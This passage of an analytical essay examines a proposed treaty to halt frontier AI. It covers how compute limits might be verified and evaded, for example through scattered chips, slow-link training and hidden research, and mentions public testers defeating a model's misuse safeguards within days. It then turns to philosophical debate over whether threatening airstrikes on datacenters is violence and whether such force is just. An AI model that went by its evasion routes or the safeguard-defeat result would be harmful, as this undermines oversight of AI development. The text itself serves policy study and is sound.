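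If the inspectors find the chips, the host has to stop the run, and the council can demand that it hand over the hardware. If the host refuses to let inspectors in, members would normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. The draft waives this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". With a 12-day deadline, a nervous government could put almost any discovery in that category. Force might also come too late. The host could already have copied the trained model to another building, in which case bombing the warehouse would destroy only the chips.

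The procedure works worse against other kinds of suspect. A country outside the treaty doesn't have to answer the coalition's questions or give it access, so members might have to rely on intelligence alone to choose between sanctions and an attack. If the warehouse were in China, the Chinese government could veto the inspection. The United States would then have to leave its suspicion unresolved, withdraw from the treaty, or use Article XII against a nuclear power.

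### Ways around the limits

Some critics of the treaty doubt that a violator would need a warehouse. It could put 16 AI chips in each of 63 offices, or spread the work over tens of thousands of ordinary servers without AI chips, as they suggest Russia might. The draft's wording covers both schemes, since it counts machines that work together as a single cluster and includes other hardware that can be adapted for AI. Finding them would be much harder, because no single site would have to look illegal.

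Spreading chips across distant sites makes secret training somewhat harder, because the chips sit idle much of the time while results travel over ordinary internet connections. If an ordinary server did a hundredth of the work of an H100, a cheat would need 100,000 of them to match the warehouse, and buying and powering that many would be hard to hide. But programmers are getting better at training over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart list this among the core difficulties of verification, and it is one reason they would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret datacenters.

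More efficient algorithms are a bigger threat to a long halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the ban's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and below 10²², where nobody has to report anything, in about eight. If the technical body kept lowering the limits, as Yudkowsky proposed, it would eventually have to supervise home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

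Their answer is the limit on research, so much depends on how well that limit works. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress again grows with the square root of effort, the four years would become roughly 13 if 10% of the effort remained and 42 if 1% did. Both the guess and the square root could be badly wrong. Still, the calculation shows that an imperfect research ban could add decades, though one that leaves a tenth of the effort in place may fall short of Yudkowsky's thirty years. A single discovery could also shorten the delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

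It is less certain that anyone could detect secret research. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of the methods with fewer than eight H100s. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so anyone cheating would eventually need a large cluster to find out which ideas are any good. If they used a declared cluster, inspectors could check the code for methods they didn't recognise.

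Scher lists 28 measures, most of them ways of checking compliance. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, but is unsure how well the full set would work. His doubts count for more than his optimism because he is also the lead author of the treaty draft and of the earlier verification paper.

AI itself may weaken these defences. A secret project today needs human experts, who can defect. Once AI systems can do most of the research, Scher points out, a cheat will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. In its 2025 commentary, the MIRI team thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could mostly let them run. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor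 what finished models are working on as well as what developers are training, and a few unregistered chips would matter more.

Chips already sold may be the slowest of these problems to solve. The coalition has to look for them even though new chips will soon outnumber them, because a cheat needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they represent. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock will shrink and become outdated unless smugglers or unmonitored factories replenish it.

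### Is a full stop easier to enforce than regulation?

Many people who find a halt unrealistic would settle for rules that let development continue, such as compulsory safety tests. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that regulating AI this way would be harder than halting it. Safety tests are useful only if someone stops the developers whose systems fail, so a regulator would need both the power to stop developers and a test that works. Krueger treats the political difficulty of agreeing to a halt separately, which makes his claim more plausible.

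The technical evidence mostly supports him on testing. Inspectors can count operations, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model is safe. Finke describes an attempt to measure how well one AI system resisted misuse. In about 3,000 hours, hired testers found no method that defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that let companies train whatever passed such a test would have allowed that system.

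The MIRI draft, however, falls far short of a full halt. It permits medium-sized training runs, exempts certain uses and keeps a list of approved techniques, and officials must decide which research is too general to allow. These provisions all require the kind of detailed judgement that makes regulation hard. A simpler halt would destroy the chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues considered this and thought it could take a country a decade or more to rebuild, giving others ample time to notice and respond. They rejected it because the world would lose the use of existing AI. Krueger's claim therefore fits this simpler halt, which almost nobody proposes, better than it fits the draft.

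The choice may also be less stark than Krueger's title suggests. *Treaties regulations and research can be complements*, a reply to him, argues that treaties and regulation deal with different problems but draw on many of the same capacities. For example, a government could use a register of chips to enforce safety tests this year and a halt later.

### Is a leaky treaty worse than none?

A harsher objection is that a treaty would stop some developers, but the wrong ones. Companies that worry about the risks would obey, and so would governments that answer to courts and a free press. A dictatorship could sign and carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. On this view, an open race is safer than a pause in which only the least scrupulous government is still developing AI.

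The objection is partly right. To find hidden clusters that satellites are likely to miss, the design relies heavily on people who are willing to talk, and talking is most dangerous in the countries that critics worry about. But the treaty would slow cheats down too. They would lose their chip suppliers and access to everyone else's published research, and they would have to work in small, secret groups. A run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take the hidden warehouse about 27 years with the same methods. Better methods would shorten that, but the cheats would have to discover most of them themselves.

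The harm from evasion therefore depends on how large a project could stay hidden. A treaty that missed 1,000 chips would still delay almost everyone by years. If it missed 100,000 chips in China while American companies paused, it would come close to a one-sided pause, in which the United States could lose its lead in about six months. The largest datacenters are the easiest to find, which makes this larger failure less likely as long as both countries allow inspections and satellite monitoring continues.

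People also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. If he is right, it hardly matters who builds it, and every year of delay is a gain. Critics who think a dictator might be able to control a superintelligence fear permanent tyranny more than extinction. For them, even a small chance of giving a dictator the lead could outweigh the benefit of delay, so only verification that was certain to work would fully satisfy them.

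A leak could also lead members to abandon the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government could face that choice even if nobody was cheating, because a search that finds nothing can't rule out a few thousand hidden chips.

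## Whether a credible threat of force is violence

Suppose a treaty like the MIRI draft worked perfectly. Its members would threaten to destroy any hidden cluster, every government would believe them, and nobody would build one, so they would never have to bomb one. Two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call this a nonviolent way to stop AI. One could point out that it hurt nobody, and the other could reply that governments obeyed because they feared bombs.

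The word "violent" matters because most people use it to criticize as well as to describe. Someone who assumes that violence is always wrong can condemn the treaty just by calling it violent, without considering how many lives it might save, while someone who assumes that lawful force is never violence can excuse the treaty just by calling it lawful. A useful definition should leave open whether it can be right to make the threat.

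### Force, violence, threats and coercion

Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, uses "force" for physical means of moving, invading or constraining a human body. He reserves "violence" for force that someone uses intentionally to injure a person, incapacitate them or cause them pain. A nurse who lifts a patient uses force but not violence. The definition leaves out damage to property, so blowing up an empty datacenter would not be violence. On a strict reading, it might also leave out a strike that killed workers, if the attackers aimed only to destroy the chips and regretted the deaths. Anderson was not writing about air raids, but hardly anyone would accept that result. A workable definition has to cover attacks that the attacker knows will probably kill people.

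The World Health Organization's definition is much wider. Its 2002 *World Report on Violence and Health* covers the intentional use of physical force or power, "threatened or actual", against oneself, another person or a group, if it causes or is very likely to cause injury, death, psychological harm, stunted development or deprivation. A husband who terrifies his wife for years without touching her is violent under this definition, which is useful to a doctor treating her. The definition makes no exception for states that act lawfully, but a threat counts only if it causes harm or is very likely to. A quiet diplomatic message that led a government to shelve its plans for a datacenter might cause none of the listed harms. But the definition could well apply if the message frightened people in the capital into sheltering in their cellars.

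A person makes a threat, in the sense used here, when he indicates that he will act against the target's interests if, and only if, the target refuses a demand. A warning differs because the speaker would not cause the harm. "Stop training that model or it will kill you" is a warning, and "stop training that model or we will bomb you" is a threat. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* argues that even an insincere threat, if credible, is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning. Someone who hears a false warning can take advice and check it, but a credible threat usually comes from someone with the power to frustrate whatever the target tries next.

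Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Most philosophers have started from Robert Nozick's more detailed 1969 account, which E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* summarises. In simplified form, one person coerces another into not doing something by knowingly threatening a consequence that makes the act substantially less attractive, in order to stop them. The target must also hold back partly to avoid that consequence, so a threat that has no effect on what they do is not coercion on Nozick's account.

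Anderson thinks an account of coercion should emphasize the power that the coercer has built up to stop other people from acting, rather than the pressure on the target, where Nozick starts. A law against murder shows the difference. Most people would not commit murder even if it were legal, so on Nozick's account the law doesn't coerce them. On Anderson's account it does, because the state has announced that it will punish murderers and has the police and prisons to do it. Similarly, Nozick's account implies that a worldwide AI treaty would coerce only the governments that wanted to build a frontier system, while Anderson's implies that it could also coerce the many that have no plans to build one.

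Some philosophers add that a threat is coercive only if it is wrongful. William Edmundson used such a theory to argue that law does not appear to be coercive, since a just state that threatens murderers with prison isn't threatening to violate their rights. Anderson would instead say that a person who holds off an attacker at gunpoint coerces him and is justified in doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Kant similarly held that coercion hinders freedom, but that a state may use it to prevent people from hindering the freedom of others. He could therefore approve of state coercion while still calling it coercion. People who say that lawful force isn't violence take Edmundson's approach, because they count force as violence only if it is wrongful.

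In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Translators have rendered his word *Gewaltsamkeit* as both "force" and "violence", so the definition does not help in choosing between the two terms. But it ties the monopoly to a territory, and a coalition that threatens a non-party claims a right to use force where another government holds that monopoly.

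Scholars of civil resistance, who study strikes, boycotts and unarmed uprisings, usually exclude both harm and threats of harm from their definitions of it. Erica Chenoweth, for example, defines civil resistance as a method by which unarmed people seek change without harming an opponent or threatening to do so. This definition still allows coercion. Gene Sharp, whose work shaped much of the field, used the term "nonviolent coercion" for cases where strikers or boycotters leave a government unable to resist their demands. An embargo on AI chips might work in the same way. Anderson accepts that economic threats can be coercive when a few suppliers can cut someone off from goods crucial to their activities, and very few companies can make frontier chips. A treaty could therefore coerce a country without threatening to injure anybody, as long as its members were willing to go no further than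 trade restrictions.

### A threat that nobody carries out

The simplest reason to call the treaty nonviolent is that a threat injures nobody if it is obeyed. That reason is enough under Anderson's definition, under which an act is violent only if it physically affects somebody's body.

A standard that counts only injuries would also make many robberies nonviolent. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, gives the example of a gunman who threatens to shoot a passer-by unless he hands over his wallet. Anderson assumes everyone would call this coercion. If the passer-by complies, nobody is hurt. Yet the threat turns a theft into a robbery, a more serious crime, and few victims would describe the experience as nonviolent. Defenders of the treaty can answer that the gunman has no right to the wallet, while the coalition is trying to save everyone's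 lives. That may be a good answer, but it argues that the threat is justified and no longer relies on the absence of injuries.

A threat also has to be believable. In Anderson's example, Smith tells Jones to pay him $50 or he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Jones has little reason to pay if he can lock the car in a garage, hit back just as hard or rely on the police. He might also wonder what Smith would gain from smashing the car after he refused. A government with a forbidden datacenter would ask similar questions. To convince it to comply without an attack, the coalition would have to prepare for one, with weapons that could reach the datacenter and leaders who would give the order.

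The coalition might privately intend never to strike, but Anderson still counts a bluff as coercion and describes bluffers as free riders. People believe an unknown gunman because other gunmen have shot victims who refused, and they would stop believing such threats if too many gunmen turned out to be bluffing. A new AI coalition would have no record of its own, so people would believe its bluff because of earlier air raids on other targets, even if the treaty itself never killed anyone.

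Some displays of strength are not threats. Anderson discusses a weakling who builds up his muscles until the local bully loses interest. He sees no need to call this coercion if the man uses his strength only to block attacks. The AI equivalent might be protecting power grids and laboratories so well that no foreign system could harm them. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone don't believe such defences would save them, so they want to stop the work in other countries, and their proposal needs a threat to do that.

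### Naming a policy after its worst outcome

The podcast host Liron Shapira debated this question with John Alioto, an engineer who has built AI systems for 25 years, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* in April 2026. The attack on Sam Altman's home had just revived the old complaint about the airstrike sentence in TIME. Shapira, who thinks the chance that AI will destroy everything people value is around 50%, conceded that an airstrike is violence. But he objected to calling a whole policy violent because of one unfortunate possible outcome, and he saw the airstrike as a caveat to the main proposal, a treaty. He thought the most realistic outcome was that all the major AI powers would sign, nobody would dare to build an illegal datacenter, and everything would be peaceful.

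People do usually name policies this way. Any speed limit carries some risk that a driver will fight the police and that an officer will shoot him, but nobody describes a speed limit as a call to shoot drivers. The comparison works because most drivers would slow down even if the police had no guns, as they do in Britain, where most officers carry none. It is harder to say whether Shapira's treaty would survive without the airstrike. In his own telling, nobody *dares* to build the datacenter. The airstrike is a remote contingency if governments obey because they too are afraid of superintelligence, but if they obey because they are afraid of the airstrike, the treaty depends on the threat he wants to treat as a minor detail.

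The argument also applies to the gunman, who would rather get the wallet without firing a shot and can expect to do so in most of his robberies. Something else has to distinguish him from the coalition. Later in the debate, Shapira said that violence in the context of law and government policy is different. That distinction relies on lawfulness and doesn't need the tree.

Alioto accused Shapira of confusing what an act is with whether it is justified or legal. "Violence is violence," he said. When Shapira described a security policy of shooting trespassers who come within reach of vital infrastructure, Alioto called the proposal violent rhetoric but said it was justified. Shapira replied that if every call for an enforced law counts as violence, he would happily agree that this one does, but he thought that definition "pathological." Alioto denied that he had gone that far and pointed out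 that enforcing a law can mean writing a parking ticket.

A club member who no longer cares about belonging can ignore the club's fines, but a driver can't resign from the state. Anderson considers even a small parking fine coercive because the state can keep raising the penalty until it has stopped the driver from doing much at all. Alioto therefore needs some way to separate laws that could end in violence from laws that prescribe it. One possible test is whether the threatened penalty is itself an injury. Officers may hurt a driver who resists being jailed, but one who goes quietly should arrive unharmed, whereas a bomb would hit a datacenter's staff whether or not they resisted.

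Alioto said he would have agreed with the TIME article if it had called for "sufficient enforcement", even though he would have understood this to include possible military action. Shapira pointed out that either wording would have the same consequences. If a proposal is violent because it would permit an airstrike, leaving out the word "airstrike" doesn't make it peaceful, and it leaves other governments less sure what they are risking. Alioto also objected that a writer with so many readers should avoid language that individuals may misinterpret and act on. Whether such language incites attacks is an empirical question that a definition of violence can't settle.

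Alioto's argument was stronger for countries outside the treaty. Shapira kept describing an airstrike on a party that had broken an agreement, but the sentence in TIME was about a country that had never made one. Alioto gave the example of France declining to sign and filling a building in Paris with GPUs, perhaps only to stream video games. If the allies bombed it, they could not say that France had broken an agreement. Shapira partly agreed. He said that if the United States and China made a treaty between themselves and then bombed Russia or France, that would not be much of an international treaty, and one could argue that the attack was lawless.

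His defence of the airstrike as ordinary law enforcement therefore depends on how many countries have joined, and he never said how many would be enough. The defence might fail even if every country except France had signed. A majority of citizens can impose a tax on the minority because they share a government that both groups helped to choose and either may run after the next election. France would share no such government with the countries that signed an AI treaty, so the French would be obeying a rule that other people had made for them.

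### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky opens *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky made the same point in his 2023 notes about jails and guards. As a boy, he concluded from O'Rourke's remark that government is violence. He still thinks that his treaty invokes force, and says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. But he now believes that violence takes two forms, and that the difference matters to the people who live with it.

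In a well-run state, he argues, people can predict when the state will use force and can avoid it. If they pay their taxes, for example, they know that nobody will shoot them. The force comes from a short list of sources, such as the national, state, county and city governments, and even someone who isn't very bright can learn their rules. In ordinary language, he claims, "violence" means force that people can neither predict nor avoid and that comes from outside any such list. He grants that predictable force may be terribly unjust, as when somebody orders a peasant to hand over two thirds of the harvest, though the peasant at least knows how to avoid a beating.

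This explains well why a firebomb frightens people more than a tax law does, but it is less convincing as an account of how people use the word "violence". Yudkowsky offers no evidence about usage, and counterexamples are easy to find. Newspapers report on police violence. A protection racket that charges every shop the same amount each Friday, and never touches a shop that pays, is both predictable and avoidable. Anderson groups mafias with states because both routinely make threats and need a reputation for enforcing them predictably. If the racketeers' threats are violent, predictability can't be what makes the state's threats nonviolent.

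Yudkowsky could answer that nobody licensed the racketeers. He says that in a good state the force comes from "specially licensed sources", but that raises the question of who may issue the licence. One reader of his essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante attacks but saw no adequate argument that the state must provide it. This reader argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was keeping to rules the king had broken, not because of its official standing. John Locke made a related point about lesser officials, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An officer may have the authority to seize a man in the street, but if he tries to break into the man's house to do it, the man may resist him as he would a robber.

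Another reader followed the essay's logic but found it surprisingly unintuitive that lawful and unlawful violence should differ, and realised the next day that this came from living in Russia. By this account, officials there write laws so that everyone will break them. The fraud law covers nearly any commerce, and the authorities used it against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. It is also a felony to call the war in Ukraine a war. Since everyone is guilty of something, the state can choose whom to punish and still claim to be enforcing the law. The example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which he limited to high-functioning states, but it does mean that people may be unable to avoid force that is called "lawful".

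The AI treaty easily passes part of his test. A published limit on chips is easy to learn, and Yudkowsky calls the ban a very small addition to the list of things that most people must not do. Under the MIRI draft, it is harder to predict who will strike and when, because any member may act on its own judgement. A government that stayed within the limits could not be sure that every member would believe it had.

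"Avoidable" is a bigger difficulty, because the people who could avoid the force may not be the people it would hit. A thief can stay out of prison by not stealing, but a cleaner in a North Korean datacenter can't cancel the project and may not know what the building is for. The country's ruler could predict the strike and prevent it, but to the cleaner it would be exactly what Yudkowsky says people ordinarily mean by violence.

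### A rule with no exceptions and one exception

After the attack on Altman's home, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz took what looks like a much stricter position in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He shares the fear that AI will kill everyone, but he wrote that political violence is never acceptable, and neither is "the threat or implication of violence", with no exceptions. He added that it would be immoral even if it were effective. Later in the piece, he praised most of the people who warn about extinction for condemning all violence "other than that required by the state's enforcement of the law".

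Taken literally, these statements conflict, because every enforced law carries a threat. They are consistent if "political violence" means violence outside the law, and Mowshowitz later writes about "extralegal" violence and threats. But his wording supports Alioto's case because it implies that state enforcement is a kind of violence he permits, whereas Shapira and Yudkowsky would prefer not to call enforcement violence.

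One of his readers objected that states are themselves built on violence and that rebelling against a corrupt one requires more of it. This is a problem for the rule as a universal principle, because it implies that the American revolutionaries were wrong to fight unless their congress already counted as a state before it won the war. The rule works much better for activists in a country with elections and working courts, because an angry young man can more easily convince himself that his own case passes some subtle test of necessity than argue his way around a flat prohibition.

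Mowshowitz can permit an airstrike on a foreign datacenter under his exception if it would enforce a law that binds the other country. If no such law exists, the threat is extralegal and he ought to condemn it in the strongest terms. Anyone who adopts his rule therefore has to settle a difficult question of international law, including what the UN Charter's ban on threats covers, before knowing whether the ultimatum is allowed.

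### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare using two cases, one in which the gunman's victim hands over the wallet and is not hurt, and one in which a citizen pays a tax on time. The gunman and the tax law both rely on a threat, and in both cases the target complies.

The third case is Little Rock, Arkansas. In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, which a federal court had ordered the city to desegregate. When a judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the Guard, and a hostile crowd gathered at the school. In a proclamation, President Eisenhower ordered the crowd to disperse. He then sent about 1,000 soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, who fixed bayonets and escorted the students inside. The soldiers caused few injuries, although one of them struck a man with a rifle butt.

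The last case is Yudkowsky's. Suppose North Korea stole some chips and built a datacenter that nobody could inspect. He would have diplomats explain that North Korea was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. Assume that North Korea never joined the treaty and that it gives in to the threat.

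| Sense of "nonviolent" | Gunman | Tax law | Little Rock | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suffers physical violence | Passes | Passes | Fails, narrowly | Passes |
| Nobody threatens physical harm | Fails | Passes, unless the taxpayer would resist arrest | Fails | Fails |
| Neither force nor threats are likely to cause harm, including psychological harm | Fails | Usually passes | Fails | Depends on how much fear it causes |
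| The target can predict and avoid the force | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes for the government, fails for the staff |
| The likeliest outcome is peaceful | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Passes if North Korea believes the threat |
| A state is enforcing its own law | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless some law binds North Korea |

Most people would want a test that separates the gunman from the soldiers at Little Rock. Counting injuries gives the wrong answer, because the soldiers hurt somebody and the gunman didn't. Asking whether the most likely outcome is peaceful doesn't separate them. Only the tests of predictability and lawful enforcement separate the soldiers and the tax collector from the gunman. The ultimatum's results on those two tests are divided or doubtful, and the tests it passes most clearly are ones the gunman also passes.

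Weber's definition helps to explain why. Faubus also commanded soldiers in uniform, and a federal court with authority over Arkansas decided which troops were enforcing the law. The United States and China have no such authority over North Korea, and there is no court that all three have agreed to obey in such a dispute. The UN Security Council might supply some of that authority, but the ultimatum as Yudkowsky describes it doesn't depend on a vote there.

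All four cases can involve coercion. On Nozick's account, the tax law coerces only those who pay partly because they fear the penalty, while Anderson would say it also coerces those who pay gladly. The ultimatum is coercive on both accounts if North Korea shuts the datacenter down because of it. If North Korea instead made the allies back down by threatening to use its nuclear weapons, of which it may have about 50, Anderson might say the allies had failed to coerce it, because he holds that a target can cancel a coercer's power with a threat of its own.

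The allies could soften the ultimatum by announcing the hour of the attack so that the staff could leave. They would then threaten only property, which Anderson's definition of violence excludes. This is probably the closest the proposal could come to a nonviolent airstrike. But the staff would be safe only if the host government let them leave, and most people would probably still call bombing an empty building violent.

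### Peaceful methods and a coercive demand

A movement can be nonviolent even if the law it wants is not. Researchers on civil resistance classify campaigns by what their members do, and people who march, strike and lobby without hurting or threatening anyone meet the definition. The American civil rights movement wanted courts and federal officers to enforce desegregation. Martin Luther King Jr., who rejected violence on principle, sent President Eisenhower a telegram supporting his stand in Little Rock on the day soldiers escorted Black students into school there. If wanting an enforced law made a movement violent, the campaigns against child labour and wife-beating would have been violent too.

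A complete pacifist would accept that conclusion. Leo Tolstoy rejected violence by the state as well as by revolutionaries, and he would have rejected a treaty that relied on missiles. Hardly anyone calling for an AI treaty goes that far. When these campaigners say they oppose violence, they generally mean that private citizens should not use it.

Peaceful methods don't make the demand peaceful, though. Crowds have marched peacefully to demand that their country go to war. A campaign for a treaty that permits airstrikes on non-parties falls somewhere between King's telegram and a march for an invasion, and it is closer to the telegram if the chance of a strike really is small. Its members can honestly call their campaign nonviolent, but they should still describe what they are asking for as a threat of armed force, as Yudkowsky does.

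Advocates of a pause would lose their claim to nonviolence if they made threats themselves. A speaker who warns an AI company that someone will get hurt unless it closes may only be predicting violence. But if he can call off the violence and uses that power to get his way, he is making the same kind of demand as a gunman.

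## Whether it can be right to threaten force to stop AI

Even if everyone agreed to call the ultimatum to North Korea violent, they would still have to decide whether the United States and China ought to deliver it. Most people think a police officer is right to threaten violence by aiming a gun at a man who is holding a knife to a hostage. Most would think it wrong for a company to threaten to close a town's only hospital unless the council drops a lawsuit, even though that threat is nonviolent.

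Philosophers usually judge such questions by just war theory, which sets moral conditions for starting and fighting wars. In an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on war, Brian Orend lists six conditions for starting a war and holds that a state must meet all of them. In a later article there, Seth Lazar treats most of them as steps towards deciding whether a war is necessary and proportionate, so failing one of these may make a war very hard to justify but doesn't rule it out. The difference matters for AI because a strike on a datacenter would have an unusual cause but might prevent enormous harm.

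### A datacenter with forty people inside

Suppose a country outside the treaty has filled a building with smuggled AI chips and is training a system more capable than any so far. The country has ignored the coalition's demands to stop. Forty people work in the building at night, including engineers, guards and cleaners.

The coalition needs a just cause to bomb it. According to Lazar, the just war tradition recognises only two: defending one's own state or an ally, and stopping atrocities so grave that they shock the conscience of mankind, in the philosopher Michael Walzer's phrase. The country has attacked nobody. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) nevertheless presents the treaty as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the danger is large enough for the comparison. But an alliance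 against an invading army fights people who intend to invade, while this country's engineers may hope to cure cancer.

Farrell argues in *Justification of Deterrent Violence* that some deterrent violence has the same justification as self-defence. His principle applies when someone knowingly, through his own wrongful conduct, forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed. It would cover a ruler who believed the warnings and built the datacenter anyway. One who sincerely thought the warnings were nonsense would be more like a courier who doesn't know that his parcel contains a bomb. Many people think it could be right to shoot the courier if nothing else would save a crowd, but they don't think he is to blame.

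Force must also be a last resort. Lazar takes this to mean that a strike is wrong if a less harmful option would avert the danger equally well. The coalition could instead cut off spare parts, sabotage the software or knock out the power lines outside the fence. If the training run will finish next week, it need not try each of these first, but it must have good reason to think they would fail. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty likewise reserves targeted military operations for cases where other methods are ineffective, and it does not oblige members to enforce the ban against non-members.

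Whether a threat of force is right also depends on what governments did years earlier. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that coordination on AI is incredibly hard, pointing out that four of the people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If she is right, a government that had refused to negotiate limits could hardly claim that bombing was its only option.

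Proportionality requires comparing the expected harm of the strike with the expected harm of doing nothing. Even a one in ten thousand chance that the datacenter would cause extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, far more than the forty deaths from the strike. But the strike might also start a war, and a 1% chance of a war that killed 100 million people would add a million expected deaths, making the strike disproportionate. The strike would also achieve nothing if the engineers had already copied the system elsewhere.

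Finally, attackers must not intentionally kill civilians. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) admits that philosophers don't agree on how to distinguish intended deaths from merely foreseen ones. On one view he describes, civilian deaths are unintended if the attackers would have achieved their aims just as well had the civilians not been there. A strike to destroy chips passes this test, because it would destroy them just as well if the building were empty. It would fail the test if the coalition timed it for the day shift to kill the best engineers.

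Someone might reply that the engineers are fair targets because they are making something that could kill everyone. Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, reports significant disagreement about how far civilians are liable to attack. The case is strongest against a chief scientist who understands the risk, and there is none against a cleaner. Since a missile would kill both, the coalition would have to defend the cleaner's death as a side effect of saving others and do what it could to prevent it, for example by announcing the time of the strike in advance.

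### Acting before there is an attack

Dipert (2006) defines preventive war as an attack on a nation that has not attacked anyone, but that others reasonably believe will attack at some later or indefinite time. Pre-emptive war is a response to an attack that seems imminent. A strike on a datacenter is almost always preventive. Even if a training run were due to end tomorrow, nobody could say that this run, rather than one three years later, would produce a superintelligence.

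Discussions usually start from Walzer's objections to preventive war, which the legal philosopher David Luban examines in *Preventive War* (2004). Walzer feared that states would fight countless pointless wars if they could attack whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later. He also thought preventive war made killing too ordinary a part of politics. Governments buy weapons and form alliances all the time, whereas a government whose army is about to attack has already moved from diplomacy to force.

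Luban bases his own case on what would happen if most states followed a rule that allowed preventive war. India and Pakistan could each attack the other, an example he takes from Henry Kissinger. Leaders would act on predictions that reasonable people dispute, and after the war nobody would learn whether those predictions had been true. The rule would also create new dangers, because each rival would know that the other was free to strike first and would have a reason to strike before it did. Dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, as Luban believes American leaders did over Iraq in 2003. He gives this less weight than the other problems, which would arise even if every government were honest.

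Most of this applies to AI. If any state may destroy a datacenter that it thinks could produce superintelligence, China may bomb one in Texas and the United States may bomb one in China, and neither could show what the destroyed datacenter would have produced. A treaty helps because it replaces each government's guess with a published limit that both have accepted, but it helps much less against a country that never accepted the limit.

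Luban does allow preventive force against a rogue state that poses a grave threat. He discusses Nazi Germany, where Hitler had praised aggression and used violence for years before he began to rearm. Only the threatened country may act, but if superintelligence threatens everyone, every country qualifies. Luban also rules out force against dangers whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions. North Korea's rulers would build the datacenter deliberately, but in Yudkowsky's scenario a machine they could not control would do the killing. The exception therefore fits North Korea's government better than it fits the danger from the datacenter, and it would not cover a French datacenter at all, since France is not a rogue state.

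Advocates of the treaty can reply that rules against preventive war rest on the assumption that countries survive their mistakes. McMahan notes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that waiting for an attack may once have seemed reasonable because successful defence was often still possible afterwards. That reason would no longer apply if superintelligence left nobody alive to mount a defence. This is probably the best argument for treating AI as a special case, but it depends on a premise close to Yudkowsky's, that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that expected a terrible but survivable accident would have much less justification for bombing anyone.

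Some philosophers would accept preventive force under supervision. In a review of the essay collection *Preemption*, Byrne reports that Allen Buchanan would require effective regulatory institutions. A treaty council might qualify if members had to ask it before striking, but the MIRI draft does not require them to ask.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even if a strike would be wrong, perhaps because the target country would retaliate with nuclear weapons, it might still seem right to threaten one if the threat would almost certainly work. Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War, when the superpowers threatened each other's cities, hoping never to have to destroy them.

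*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a country that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by truly intending to retaliate against innocent people, since its enemy would detect a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack would, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

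Kavka assumes that when a great many lives are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Within those limits, the country should form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

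This contradicts the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. For example, a man who plans a murder is no less bad if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can act. Kavka answers that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the person who made the threat never has to carry it out.

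It also follows that a good and rational leader can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Only a worse person could do the right thing, so she might have a duty to corrupt herself, for instance through re-education that made her vengeful. She could also hand the decision to someone known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliated automatically.

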